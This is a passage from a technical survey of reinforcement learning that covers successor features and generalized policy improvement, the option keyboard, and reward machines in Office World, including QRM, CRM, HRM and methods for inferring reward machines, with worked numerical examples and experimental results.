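With $\gamma = 0.9$, errors of 0.05 could cost as much as 1, which is most of the difference between the two routes.

GPI may not find the best policy. Suppose fruit C, rather than B, is worth 5. Both stored routes leave C until last and are worth 3.428, while going to C first would yield 5.478. GPI doesn't find that route because either stored policy would turn the agent round after a step into arm C. It would find the route if one stored policy ate any fruit within one step before returning to the fixed order. A step into arm C would then have the value 5.478, even though that policy itself would have gone to A. The routes GPI can find therefore depend partly on how the stored policies behave in places they don't normally visit.

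A further theorem limits how far GPI can fall short of the optimum. Let $w$ be the current prices and $w_j$ the prices for which stored policy $j$ is optimal. Then

$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\Big),$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest length of a feature vector. An agent that has solved a similar task should thus do well on a new one. The bound can be very loose, though. If the agent has only a policy that is optimal when every fruit is worth 1, and fruit B rises to 5, the loss is at most 2/0.1 × 4 = 80. No policy in the maze can collect more than 5.478.

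### Collecting objects and moving a robot arm

Barreto and colleagues first tested the method in a space of four rooms containing 12 objects of three kinds. The agent had to reach a goal in the farthest room, picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones on the way. Every 20,000 steps, the experimenters started a new task by drawing a new reward between −1 and 1 for each kind of object. They ran 250 tasks in a row and signaled to the agents when each one began. The four features recorded contact with each kind of object and with the goal.

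The experiment compared three agents over 30 runs: ordinary Q-learning, a version of Q-learning that sometimes followed its old policies, and one with successor features and GPI. Reusing old policies roughly doubled the average return of ordinary Q-learning. The agent with successor features and GPI earned more than twice the average return of the agent that reused old policies.

In some versions, the agent learned its features from data that Q-learning collected in the first 20 tasks. These versions reached good performance faster than the one with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned features were active over most of the space, giving the agent more frequent feedback. If so, the learned features were useful partly because they weren't clean indicators of events.

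The other test used a simulated two-joint robot arm with 12 target positions, four for training and eight for testing. The successor-feature agent used a deep Q-network to learn its counts. It quickly reached near-optimal performance on each training target, and practice on one target also improved its performance on the others, including the test targets. The features help explain this, because they were the negative distances to all 12 targets. The agent had no policy trained for a test target, but it had learned to predict how far from that target its existing policies would take the arm.

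### The option keyboard

Fixed weights on events describe many goals poorly. Food, for example, is good for a hungry animal but bad for one that has eaten too much. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) lets the agent change the weights as it acts. The agent stores options, which are policies with a rule for when to stop, like MAXQ subtasks. Each option is like a piano key, and a set of weights is like a chord. A higher-level learner chooses the weights, and GPI selects actions for them until stopping has the highest value. The learner then chooses new weights.

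"The Option Keyboard" uses a foraging world in which an agent walks around a grid eating three types of food, which contain two nutrients in different proportions. Both nutrient levels fall at every step, and the agent has to keep them within a target range. At any moment it may want more of a nutrient, want to avoid it or not care, so $m$ nutrients give $3^m$ possible preferences, or 59,049 for ten nutrients. The keyboard needed only one option per nutrient. Each option was evaluated for both nutrients, which made four value functions in all. The learner chose among eight combinations of weights.

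Barreto and colleagues ran two scenarios with different target ranges. One comparison agent could use only the two basic options, and another had no options. Which of the two did better depended strongly on the scenario. The keyboard could produce useful behaviour even where the basic options were of little use on their own.

The second experiment is a better test of sparse reward. A simulated four-legged robot with eight controllable joints received a reward of 1 only when it reached a target, which then moved. The keyboard had three options for walking in directions 120 degrees apart. By weighting the sideways and forward components of movement, the agent could make the robot walk in other directions without further training. This keyboard agent did much better than an agent with only the three basic directions. Direct control of the joints worked poorly because the robot needed a long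 run of lucky actions to reach the target. With more directions to choose from, the keyboard agent learned more slowly but performed better in the end.

They also tried adding up the values of separately optimised skills, much as the values from separate Q-learning heads are added up in Ms. Pac-Man. GPI, which evaluates each stored option for the whole weighted goal before choosing between them, did better.

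The keyboard still needs the right options. For rewards that are linear in the features, an agent could store a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every possible weighting, but this set often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, build a smaller set. Their algorithm starts with one policy, looks for weightings that the keyboard can't yet solve optimally, learns a policy for one of them and repeats. They prove that the final set is enough to solve every linear task and some non-linear ones. In their experiments, the method beat other GPI-based methods, by a larger margin when there were more features.

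### Where the features come from

In the maze, the events are obvious, but an agent that sees only images has to learn its features. It can't train features and counts together only to satisfy the Bellman equation, because the features may collapse to a constant, as *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) explains. If every feature always equals $c$, setting every count to $c/(1-\gamma)$ satisfies the equation perfectly, but the features don't distinguish one state from another. *Deep Successor Reinforcement Learning* (2016) avoided this by requiring the features to predict reward and to contain enough information to reconstruct the image.

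Recent work looks for features that will suit rewards nobody has specified yet. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, considers three kinds of random task: reaching a random state, collecting dense random rewards, and collecting a few scattered rewards. The best features turn out to be the same for all three. In the simplest case, where the environment is deterministic and $\gamma$ is close to 1, they are the leading eigenfunctions of

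$$\Delta^{-1} + (\Delta^{-1})^*, \qquad \Delta = I - \gamma P^{\pi_0},$$

where $\pi_0$ is a reference policy and the star denotes the adjoint, which corresponds to running the process backwards in time. These features contain long-range information about reward, such as which part of the environment it is in. The result assumes that new policies stay close to the reference policy, and Ollivier gives no algorithm for learning the features.

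*Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (2026) uses eigenvectors of the transition matrix as features, so the counts take little computation. The expected value of a feature with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $\lambda$ at each step, so its discounted total is the feature divided by $1-\gamma\lambda$. The agent then has to learn only the reward weights.

Features like these may work very well for transfer but reveal little about reward sources. Suppose we replace the features for fruits A and B with "A plus B" and "A minus B". Reward weights of 1 and 5 become 3 and −2, since 3(A + B) − 2(A − B) = A + 5B. All the Q-values stay the same, but neither head corresponds to a fruit. Good performance on new tasks therefore doesn't show whether an agent has learned the events a person would name.

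*Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026) comes closer to separating them. It builds predictions from longer segments of behaviour and breaks them down into sparse, localised, non-negative factors. Because the factors are non-negative, none can represent "A minus B", but one could still represent "A plus B". A localised factor may also correspond to a region of the map, as in Grimm and Singh's Atari splits, rather than to a kind of event.

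### What prices on events cannot express

If the reward isn't linear in the features, the counts may not be enough to evaluate a policy. For example, one policy might collect A alone half the time and B alone the other half, while another collects both fruits half the time and neither the other half. Ignoring discounting, both policies have an average count of 0.5 for each fruit. If the agent is rewarded only for a complete pair, the first policy gets nothing and the second gets half the reward on average. Separate rewards for A and B can't capture this difference because they would give both policies the same value.

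A designer can always add "completed the pair" as another feature. Barreto and colleagues point out that their reward formula isn't restrictive, because the reward itself can be a feature. But the agent would need to have learned its count for this feature in advance, so the designer has to anticipate what future tasks will reward.

Events that give reward only once cause a related difficulty. In the four rooms, an object disappears when the agent picks it up, so the state has to record which of the 12 objects remain. That gives 4,096 combinations for every position, even though only four reward weights matter. The agents used a linear approximation that added a term for position to a term for the list of collected objects. A missing object therefore changed the estimated value of moving left by the same amount at every position. Ordinary Q-learning had the same limitation, so the comparison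 was fair, but neither agent could represent the values exactly. If an event can happen repeatedly but is rewarded only the first time, such as opening a door, the feature has to be "opened the door for the first time", and the state has to record whether that has happened.

Rewards that depend on the order of events also require memory. If an agent is rewarded for eating B only after A, a fixed weight on B can't express the reward, because the value of eating B depends on whether the agent has already eaten A. Office World handles such tasks with a machine that keeps track of past events.

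The counts also become wrong if the environment changes. Lengthening arm B wouldn't change the fruit's reward, but it would delay every visit to the fruit. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) adds a second set of weights that describes how the environment responds to actions. On a grid with unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics, its agent reached 93.6% policy accuracy, compared with 86.7% for an earlier successor-feature method. The same network reached 91.3% when only the dynamics varied during training, and 86.8% when only the rewards varied. The approach assumes that the new dynamics are a weighted mixture of known ones.

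### Adding up separate goals

Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) make a broader objection in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*. They argue that when rewards are sparse and the environment has many variables, nobody knows how to optimise a separate value function for each goal and add these up to get the true value of reaching the goals in sequence.

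Suppose the agent in the maze has three skills, each optimised to reach one fruit, and uses them in the order A, B, C. Fruit A is two steps from the centre, and each later fruit is four steps from the one before. The skills' values, each measured from where that skill starts, are 0.9, 0.729 and 0.729, which add up to 2.358. The true value of the route is 1.878. The sum is too high because the values for B and C are not discounted for the steps the agent has already taken.

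Ringstrom and Schrater's objection applies to building a new sequence from values the agent learned separately. It doesn't contradict the formula behind successor features. The counts of 0.900, 0.590 and 0.387 add up correctly because all three cover the whole route.

In the maze, the agent can get the right answer by multiplying as well as adding. When a skill has a reward of 1 and always ends in the same state, $\gamma$ times its value is the discount that applies to everything after it. So

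$$v = v_A + \gamma v_A\,(v_B + \gamma v_B v_C) = 0.9 + 0.81 \times 1.207 = 1.878.$$

This still works if a skill sometimes fails, provided that failure ends the episode with no reward. It stops working when timing matters for some other reason. For example, a skill that always arrives on step 4 and a skill that has an 81% chance of arriving on step 2 and otherwise fails can both have a value of 0.729. If the gate to the next goal closes after step 3, only the second skill can get the agent through, but an agent that has stored only values can't tell which one to use.

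Ringstrom and Schrater therefore store the probability that a skill will end in each state at each time, separately for success and failure. An agent can chain these probabilities to predict where and when a sequence of skills will end. In their main example, a honey badger has to fetch a key, honey and flowers for a friend without dying of thirst. The predicted chance of success is 0.3, and the agent can see at which stage each failure would occur. They criticise the successor representation because it merges this information into discounted totals, which can't be chained in the same way.

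Separate values do add up in one case, when the environment is deterministic and the agent is minimising the length of its path. The total is then the sum of the lengths of the successive stages, which in the maze is 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 steps.

Their argument about what a sum of local values leaves out is convincing, but it doesn't prove that no useful split exists. With their own method, searching for a sequence of skills can take exponential time, and they leave to future work how best to adapt a plan in a random environment. They consider direct comparisons with reward-maximising methods tricky and make their case mainly through theory and examples.

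### Combining goals with logic

Reward weights express how much each event matters, but some tasks are defined by which outcomes are acceptable. Suppose an episode ends when the agent eats any fruit. In one task, fruits A and B are acceptable, and in another, B and C are. Only B satisfies both tasks. If we add the two rewards, A and C are worth 1 and B is worth 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent would still choose A if B were seven steps farther away, because $2 \times 0.9^7 \approx 0.96$ is less than 1.

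Boolean task algebra, which Geraud Nangue Tasse, Steven James and Benjamin Rosman introduced in 2020, treats tasks as logical statements about where the agent may finish. It combines stored values by taking their minimum for "and" and their maximum for "or", and it has a corresponding operation for "not". Each stored value function keeps a separate value for every goal, so for "and" the agent can take the minimum for each goal and then pick the goal with the highest result. Without separate values, the agent might go left because each task has a good goal there, even if no goal on the left satisfies both.

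"And" here refers to a single final outcome, so "eat A and eat C" has no solution in this version of the maze, because the first bite ends the episode. Additive reward weights are better suited to the original maze, where the agent can collect both fruits and the order affects only how soon it gets them.

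## Office World: reward that depends on which events have happened

Researchers often use Office World to study rewards that depend on the order of events. It is a grid 12 cells wide and 9 high. Some cells contain coffee machines, mail, an office, or decorations that break if the agent steps on them, and four others are marked A to D. The agent moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions and observes only its position.

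In the coffee task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for picking up coffee and then bringing it to the office. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that starts at cell (4,6). The agent goes left to the coffee machine at (3,6), returns to (4,6), and goes down twice to the office at (4,4). The last move earns 1. If the agent had gone down twice from the start, it would have made the same last move, from (4,5) to (4,4), but earned nothing, so the reward can't be a function of position and action alone.

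For this task, the agent only needs to remember whether it has coffee. If it added its entire history to the state, it would almost never be in the same state twice and would have little chance to learn from repetition.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, supply this memory with a finite-state machine. Its input after each transition is the set $\ell$ of events from the labelling function $L(s,a,s')$, such as {coffee}. A reward machine has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and usually some terminal states that end the episode. Two functions define what happens when events $\ell$ occur in machine state $u$:

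$$u' = \delta_u(u,\ell) \quad \text{(next machine state)}, \qquad r = \delta_r(u,\ell) \quad \text{(reward)}.$$

This is the simple version. In the general version, each machine state outputs a reward function, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot applies.

The machine for the coffee task has two ordinary states, "no coffee" and "coffee", and starts in "no coffee". Picking up coffee moves it to "coffee". Reaching the office in that state ends the episode with a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the episode with no reward. Any other event, including reaching the office without coffee, leaves the state unchanged and gives no reward.

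| Step | Move | New position | Events | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | (3,6) | Coffee | Coffee | 0 |
| 2 | Right | (4,6) | None | Coffee | 0 |
| 3 | Down | (4,5) | None | Coffee | 0 |
| 4 | Down | (4,4) | Office | Finished | 1 |

Reward machines can express sequences, loops, prohibitions and subtasks that the agent may do in either order. In general, they can distinguish histories that a finite set of regular expressions can tell apart. For example, a machine can reward every third delivery, but it can't keep an unlimited count of deliveries because it has a finite number of states.

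Reward machines rely on a labelling function to detect events, and a person usually has to write it. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, point out that without a suitable event, a reward machine can't even express a reward for reaching one particular cell. Their symbolic reward machines instead use formulas to test the raw state, such as whether a coordinate lies in a certain range. Agents with these machines learned as well as agents with standard reward machines.

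### One value function for each machine state

Pairing the agent's position $s$ with the machine state $u$ makes the reward Markovian again, because the reward and the next pair depend only on the current pair and action. The labelling function gives the events in each transition, and those events and $u$ determine the reward and the next machine state. The coffee task has 108 × 2 = 216 non-terminal pairs, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use them as states.

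The agent now has one value function for each machine state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, cell (4,6) is worth 0.729 without coffee, because the reward is four steps away, and 0.9 with coffee, because it is two steps away. The agent uses only the value for the current machine state, so it doesn't need an aggregator. Adding the two values would be meaningless.

The value functions are linked where the reward machine changes state. After one step from (4,6), the agent is at the coffee machine with coffee, and its position is worth 0.81 in the "coffee" table. The step's value in the "no coffee" table is therefore 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Splitting the reward by source wouldn't help here, since all of the 0.729 would be attributed to the delivery, the only source, and none to picking up coffee.

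### Learning for every machine state at once

The simplest algorithm, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call the cross-product baseline, runs ordinary Q-learning on the pairs. It is wasteful because the agent has to learn its way around the building twice, once with coffee and once without.

Their method of Q-learning for reward machines, or QRM, avoids this by keeping one Q-table $Q_u$ per machine state and updating all of them after every step:

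1. The agent chooses an action $a$ using the table for the current machine state, and observes the next position $s'$.
2. The labelling function returns the events $\ell$.
3. For every machine state $u$, including those the machine isn't in, the algorithm looks up the reward $\delta_r(u,\ell)$ and the next machine state $u' = \delta_u(u,\ell)$.
4. It moves $Q_u(s,a)$ a little towards $\delta_r(u,\ell) + \gamma \max_b Q_{u'}(s',b)$, or towards the reward alone if the episode would have ended.

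Suppose the agent steps from (4,5) into the office without coffee. The baseline learns only that this step earned no reward. QRM also updates the "coffee" table, where the same step would have earned a reward of 1. By the time the agent first finds coffee, it may already have learned the way to the office.

A later version, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), does the same thing by creating one artificial experience for each machine state after every step and passing them all to a standard learning algorithm. Its updates are identical to QRM's when values are stored in tables. With neural networks, QRM needs a separate network for each machine state, while CRM can train one network that takes the machine state as an input. The learning algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy wouldn't have chosen.

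Tabular CRM converges to an optimal policy as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every pair of environment state and machine state. The proof works because the machine state doesn't affect how the environment responds to an action, so each observed transition is a valid sample for every machine state. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses the same argument for a wider class of automata. The argument would fail if, for example, carrying coffee made the robot slip more often and the environment state didn't record what the robot was carrying.

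### One skill for each change of machine state

The hierarchical variant, HRM, turns the machine into a set of skills, or options, each trained to move the machine from one particular state to another. If the agent has to deliver both coffee and mail, for example, it can learn one skill for getting coffee first and another for getting mail first. A higher-level policy chooses between them based on the agent's position, and the chosen skill runs until the machine changes state.

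The algorithm trains each skill on the machine's usual reward plus a bonus for causing the intended change. It can also subtract a penalty for causing a different change. At every step, the algorithm updates all the skills, because it can work out what reward each would have earned. The higher-level policy learns only from the machine's usual reward.

HRM can learn a worse policy because each skill is trained to finish as soon as possible, regardless of what comes next. In Office World, the skill for getting coffee takes the agent to the nearest coffee machine, even if using one farther away would make the whole trip shorter. Dietterich's robot chose the wrong door for the same reason.

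Toro Icarte and colleagues also tried reward shaping, which adds extra rewards that speed up learning without changing which policies are optimal. They treat the reward machine as a small MDP in which the agent can trigger any event, and compute the value $v(u)$ of each machine state. Each step then earns an extra $v(u) - \gamma v(u')$. In the coffee task, $v$ is 0.9 without coffee and 1 with coffee, so an uneventful step earns an extra 0.09 before the agent has coffee and 0.1 afterwards. Terminal states have value 0, so even breaking a decoration earns an extra 0.9 or 1.

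### Results in grids, water and a running robot

All the agents in the experiments had the correct reward machine and observed its current state. This makes the cross-product baseline a fair comparison, since it lacked only the methods for exploiting the machine's structure.

In Office World, the agents had to learn four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and visiting A, B, C and D, all without breaking decorations. Over 60 runs, CRM quickly learned all four optimally and far outperformed the baseline. HRM learned faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies. When the agents had to learn only to deliver both items, the results were similar, but CRM's lead over the baseline was smaller.

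The second test used Craft World, a Minecraft-like grid with ten tasks. To make a bridge, for instance, the agent has to collect iron and wood in either order and then use a factory. Toro Icarte and colleagues call using Q-learning alone "hopeless" in Craft World, where rewards are sparser than in the first test and the baseline fell much further behind.

In Water World, the agent steers a ball around a box and has to touch other moving balls in a specified order. Positions and speeds are continuous, so the agents used deep networks. CRM again found the best policies, and HRM again learned faster at first but ended with worse ones. QRM did about as well as CRM with small networks of six layers and 64 units per layer, while CRM needed three layers of 1,024 units each.

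The last two tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints, and averaged 20 runs for each task. In the first, the robot received a reward of 1,000 for every lap between two points, minus a small penalty for using force. By the end of training, CRM completed about nine laps per episode and HRM about six. HRM's skills ran at full speed up to each turning point, so the robot overshot it, while CRM learned to slow down beforehand. Used alone, DDPG, the standard algorithm underlying both methods, did no better than random movement after 30 million steps.

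The second task was to run past a series of markers, with a reward of 1,000 only at the last. HRM did best, reaching the end in under 90 steps. CRM took 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. CRM's imagined machine states don't help if the robot never gets near the final marker, because none of them would have brought the reward. HRM gave each skill a bonus at its own marker, and running to each marker as fast as possible was close to the best policy for the whole course.

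Reward shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the grid environments but made HRM worse. It lowered every method's performance when the agents learned all the Water World tasks together, and it didn't help in HalfCheetah.

CRM and HRM need less experience than the baseline but more computation. Training on all the Craft World tasks took 1.3 minutes for the baseline, 49 for CRM and 62 for HRM. The extra computation is worthwhile when experience comes from a physical robot, but less so when simulation is fast.

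*Do It for HER* (2026) tries to make sparse rewards easier to learn from in continuous control by combining counterfactual experience with hindsight experience replay. Hindsight experience replay lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by treating a state it did reach as the goal. A machine with five states would turn each attempt into ten artificial ones.

An agent can learn from even less experience if it builds a model of the environment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi, 2025) introduces QR-Max, an algorithm that learns only once where each action leads from each position and uses the result for every machine state. Suppose Office World has a machine with ten states and the agent needs 20 samples to trust an estimate. Learning each combination of position, machine state and action separately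 takes 108 × 10 × 4 × 20 = 86,400 samples. QR-Max needs 108 × 4 × 20 = 8,640 for the building and at most 1,080 more observations for the machine, because it needs to see each combination of machine state and new position only once. On five maps with seven reward machines each, QR-Max was 10 to 100 times more sample-efficient than QRM and several other methods.

### Dividing a machine among several agents

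When a team shares one reward machine, every agent gets the reward, including any that did nothing. *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams* (Shah, Lauffer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two of three robots must meet at headquarters before the team visits two repair stations. If two robots do all the work, the third learns that it gets the reward even when it stands still.

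One solution is to give each robot a smaller machine that ignores events irrelevant to its part of the task. A task can often be divided in several valid ways, and the best may depend on unknown features of the map, such as a hazardous area that only one robot can enter at a time. Shah and colleagues' method tries different divisions during training and increasingly favours those that work well, while still occasionally testing the others. It beat the comparison methods in several cooperative environments.

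### Noisy payoffs

A standard reward machine always gives the same reward for the same events in the same machine state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) describes a mining task where that reward can vary. The agent has to find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and take it to market without stepping into a trap. Purity and prices vary, so a load of platinum might earn a reward of 0.95 on one trip and 1 on the next.

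A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over a bounded range, and the agent's reward is a random sample from it. If the agent knows the machine, QRM can draw a sample for each machine state and still find the optimal policy, since Q-learning works with random rewards. Two machines with the same structure and the same average rewards lead to the same optimal policy, so the agent doesn't need to know the exact distributions.

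Noise causes much more trouble when the agent has to infer the reward machine. If the same sequence of events produces different rewards, no ordinary reward machine fits the data. Even if no sequence repeats, the algorithm may keep adding states to explain random variation.

Corazza and colleagues' algorithm, SRMI, assumes the agent knows a bound $\epsilon$ on the noise. It looks for the smallest machine whose average reward for each transition is within $\epsilon$ of every reward observed there. If a new observation doesn't fit, the algorithm first tries to adjust the averages. If that fails, it uses a constraint solver to find a new structure.

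A machine that passes this test can still have very inaccurate averages. Suppose one event gives a reward between 0 and 1 and another between 10 and 100, so $\epsilon$ is 45. For the first event, any average from −44 to 45 fits every possible observation. SRMI therefore re-estimates the averages from the recorded rewards after each revision. It also has to assume that real differences between rewards remain detectable despite the noise. If one reward ranges from 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 0 to 1, a single band of width $2\epsilon$ covers both, and the algorithm may wrongly merge them.

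In the mining task, SRMI reached the optimal policy faster than a method that repeated each surprising run 20 times and averaged the rewards. JIRP, an algorithm for inferring ordinary reward machines, tried larger and larger machines until it ran out of time. SRMI also learned the optimal policy in a noisy farming task, where the averaging method got stuck because the same run rarely recurred. When Corazza and colleagues removed the noise from both tasks, all three methods did equally well.

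### Structural sparsity

People usually call a reward sparse if it seldom arrives. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) use reward machines to define a different kind of sparsity, for agents that can't see the whole state and must remember what they saw earlier. They ask whether a reward machine could reproduce the reward without storing something the agent needs to know.

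A reward machine encodes a task if it gives every policy the same expected return as the real reward. A machine is perfect if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. A reward is structurally dense if at least one machine encodes the task and every machine that encodes it is perfect. Otherwise, the reward is structurally sparse.

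In MysteryPath, the agent has to follow an invisible path to a visible goal, and any step off the path sends it back to the start. A one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 at the goal encodes this task. But the machine doesn't record which steps were safe, so it isn't perfect and the reward is structurally sparse.

In MiniGrid-MemoryS13, the agent sees an object near the start, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at a junction. The raw task is also structurally sparse, but only because parts of the corridor look alike, so even a machine that records the object can't predict the next view. Malegaonkar and colleagues remove this ambiguity by reducing the task to a start, a room with the object, a junction and an end, and prove that the reduced task's reward is structurally dense.

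The proof compares two policies that differ only in which object they pick at the junction after a particular history. Their expected returns differ in proportion to

$$\Pr(\text{A is correct} \mid \text{history}) - \Pr(\text{B is correct} \mid \text{history}),$$

which is 1 if the agent saw A, −1 if it saw B and 0 if it saw neither. A machine that encodes the task has to reproduce this difference, and its future rewards depend only on its state and what happens next. It therefore needs a different state for each of the three cases.

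Even when a reward is structurally dense, an agent may not be able to tell from it what to do next. In the reduced task, looking at the object brings no immediate reward, so an agent that considers only the next reward chooses at random among four actions at the start and looks a quarter of the time. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its expected return is 0.54, compared with 0.81 for an agent that always looks. Malegaonkar and colleagues call this problem potential sparsity, because suitable reward shaping could correct the agent's choice.

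The experiments used five kinds of network with memory and one without, with ten runs for each combination of network, task and reward. Some agents also received E3B, an exploration bonus for observations that are new within the episode. The table gives success rates; guessing in MemoryS13 yields 0.50.

| Network | MemoryS13, no bonus | MemoryS13, E3B | MysteryPath, no bonus | MysteryPath, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
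| GRU | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| RetNet | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| No memory | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

In MemoryS13, the bonus raised the three networks that had been performing at chance to at least 0.91. The agent only has to remember one of two objects there, and any of these memories can do that once the agent has learned to look. In MysteryPath, the agent has to remember a whole path, and the bonus helped some networks far more than others.

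What the reward was for mattered more than how often it arrived. When MysteryPath also rewarded progress along the path, RetNet reached 0.75 without a bonus, and adding E3B lowered this to 0.61. When it instead rewarded returning to familiar cells, RetNet reached only 0.07 without a bonus, and E3B raised this to 0.55. A small penalty for stepping off the path did not change the best policy, but without a bonus it reduced every network's success rate to zero, because the agents stayed on cells they had already visited safely and never reached the goal.

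These experiments give good reason to look beyond the frequency of reward, but they support the formal classification less strongly. MysteryPath and the raw version of MemoryS13 are both structurally sparse, so the definition separates them only after someone chooses how to simplify each task. Malegaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that they base their explanation of why the bonus worked differently in these two tasks on the experiments, not on a theorem. Some tasks also have no finite encoding machine. If an agent can take any number of noisy peeks at a hidden coin before betting on it, each peek can change the odds, and no finite set of machine states can represent all the possible odds.

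## Learning the events and the reward machine from experience

In Office World, a designer wrote both the labelling function and the reward machine by hand. An agent can instead learn either or both from experience.

### The smallest machine that fits

When the agent has a reliable labelling function but no reward machine, Krug and Neider use the same basic loop as JIRP, the inference algorithm that failed on noisy payoffs. The agent starts by guessing a one-state machine and learns a policy for it. While learning, if the agent receives a different reward from the one the machine outputs, it stores the run as a counterexample. A constraint solver then looks for a machine that reproduces the rewards in every stored run, trying one state, then two, and so on, so the machine it finds has as few states as possible. The agent then starts learning its policy again.

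In the coffee task, suppose the first guess outputs 0 whatever happens. The table leaves out steps on which no event occurs.

| Run | Events | Rewards | Smallest machine that fits all runs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coffee, office | 0, 1 | One state, in which reaching the office earns 1 |
| 2 | Office | 0 | Two states, with coffee leading from the first to the second; the office earns 1 only in the second |

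The second run shows that the machine needs a second state, because in a one-state machine reaching the office would have to earn both 1 and 0. But both runs fit equally well with a machine in which reaching the office also leads to the second state, so that going to the office twice would earn 1. The agent will only discover that this machine is wrong by going there twice without coffee.

Krug and Neider prove that if every possible sequence of states keeps recurring, the agent eventually infers a reward machine that gives the right reward on every run that can occur. This can take a very long time when rewards are sparse. Until the agent finds a reward, nothing it has seen contradicts its first guess, so it still needs to explore.

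The smallest reward machine may also leave out something important. Parac and colleagues describe a building in which the only way to the office leads past the coffee machine, so the smallest reward machine that fits can leave out coffee. It predicts every reward correctly in that building. But if someone opened a second door to the office, it would be wrong, and anyone who had read it would misunderstand the task.

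### Inferring a machine from an expert's behaviour

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) uses neither rewards nor labels. Its algorithm must recover both the reward machine and the labelling function from the behaviour of an expert at the task.

Suppose a robot patrols rooms A, B, C and D in that order. If it tends to turn left in a cell after one history and right in the same cell after another, the two histories must have left its reward machine in different states. Identical behaviour doesn't show that the machine states are the same, since two different states may lead to the same action. The algorithm collects every pair of histories that lead to different behaviour in the same cell. A solver then assigns a label to every cell and a transition to every combination of label and machine state, so that the histories in each pair end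 in different machine states. This gives the machine's structure, and a separate step, taken from earlier work, recovers the rewards.

Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than $|\mathcal{S}|\,u_{\max}^2$ steps add no information, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. For a 4-by-4 grid and four machine states, this bound is 256 steps, but histories of nine steps were enough in both of their main tests, which used grids of that size. One test was the patrol, and the other was a warehouse task in which the robot had to go back and forth between a pickup and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. The solver found 36 solutions for the patrol and 12 for the warehouse. Within each task, the solutions differed only in the names of the labels and machine states.

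Even nine steps produced about 414 million pairs of histories for the patrol, which took up 24.76 GB. Active data collection reduces the number of pairs by using only histories that are likely to be informative. The algorithm samples the machines that still fit the data and looks for a pair of longer histories that end in the same state in some machines and in different states in others, ideally with an even split. It then checks what the expert does after each history. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, the algorithm can discard every machine in which they end in the same state.

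For the patrol, the active method started from all histories of up to six steps, which left 1,152 solutions. It then made up to 250 queries for each additional step. With samples of 200 machines, 96.6% of 30 trials had narrowed the solutions down to the correct 36 by step 13, while random queries still left 378 solutions on average. The active method stored about 292,000 pairs in 0.147 GB. It took 3,545 seconds, most of it spent solving the initial six-step problem, compared with 7,186 seconds for the exhaustive method. In the warehouse, samples of 100 machines led to the correct solutions in all 15 trials by step 12, while random queries had made no real progress by step 20.

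These are good results for so little information, but the algorithm needs a model of the environment and the expert's exact action probabilities after any history it queries. It recovers the structure of a task that an expert can already do, so it doesn't help an agent still looking for its first reward.

### Formulas in place of event detectors

An agent can also infer a symbolic reward machine, whose transitions have formulas over the raw state, called guards, instead of event labels. The guard for reaching an office might be $5 \le x < 6$ and $5 \le y < 6$. The solver has to find the guards as well as the machine's structure.

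In the easier version of Krug and Neider's algorithm, a person lists the formulas that the machine may use. In the harder version, a person supplies only a template, such as a box with an unknown lower and upper bound for each variable, and the solver fills in the numbers. Two boxes might overlap, which would leave the machine with two possible next states. Checking every point for overlaps would slow the solver down badly, so the algorithm rules them out by construction. If $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_f$ are the boxes available in some machine state, guard $i$ is

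$$\varphi_i = \psi_i \wedge \bigwedge_{j \ne i} \neg \psi_j,$$

which holds only where box $i$ applies and no other box does.

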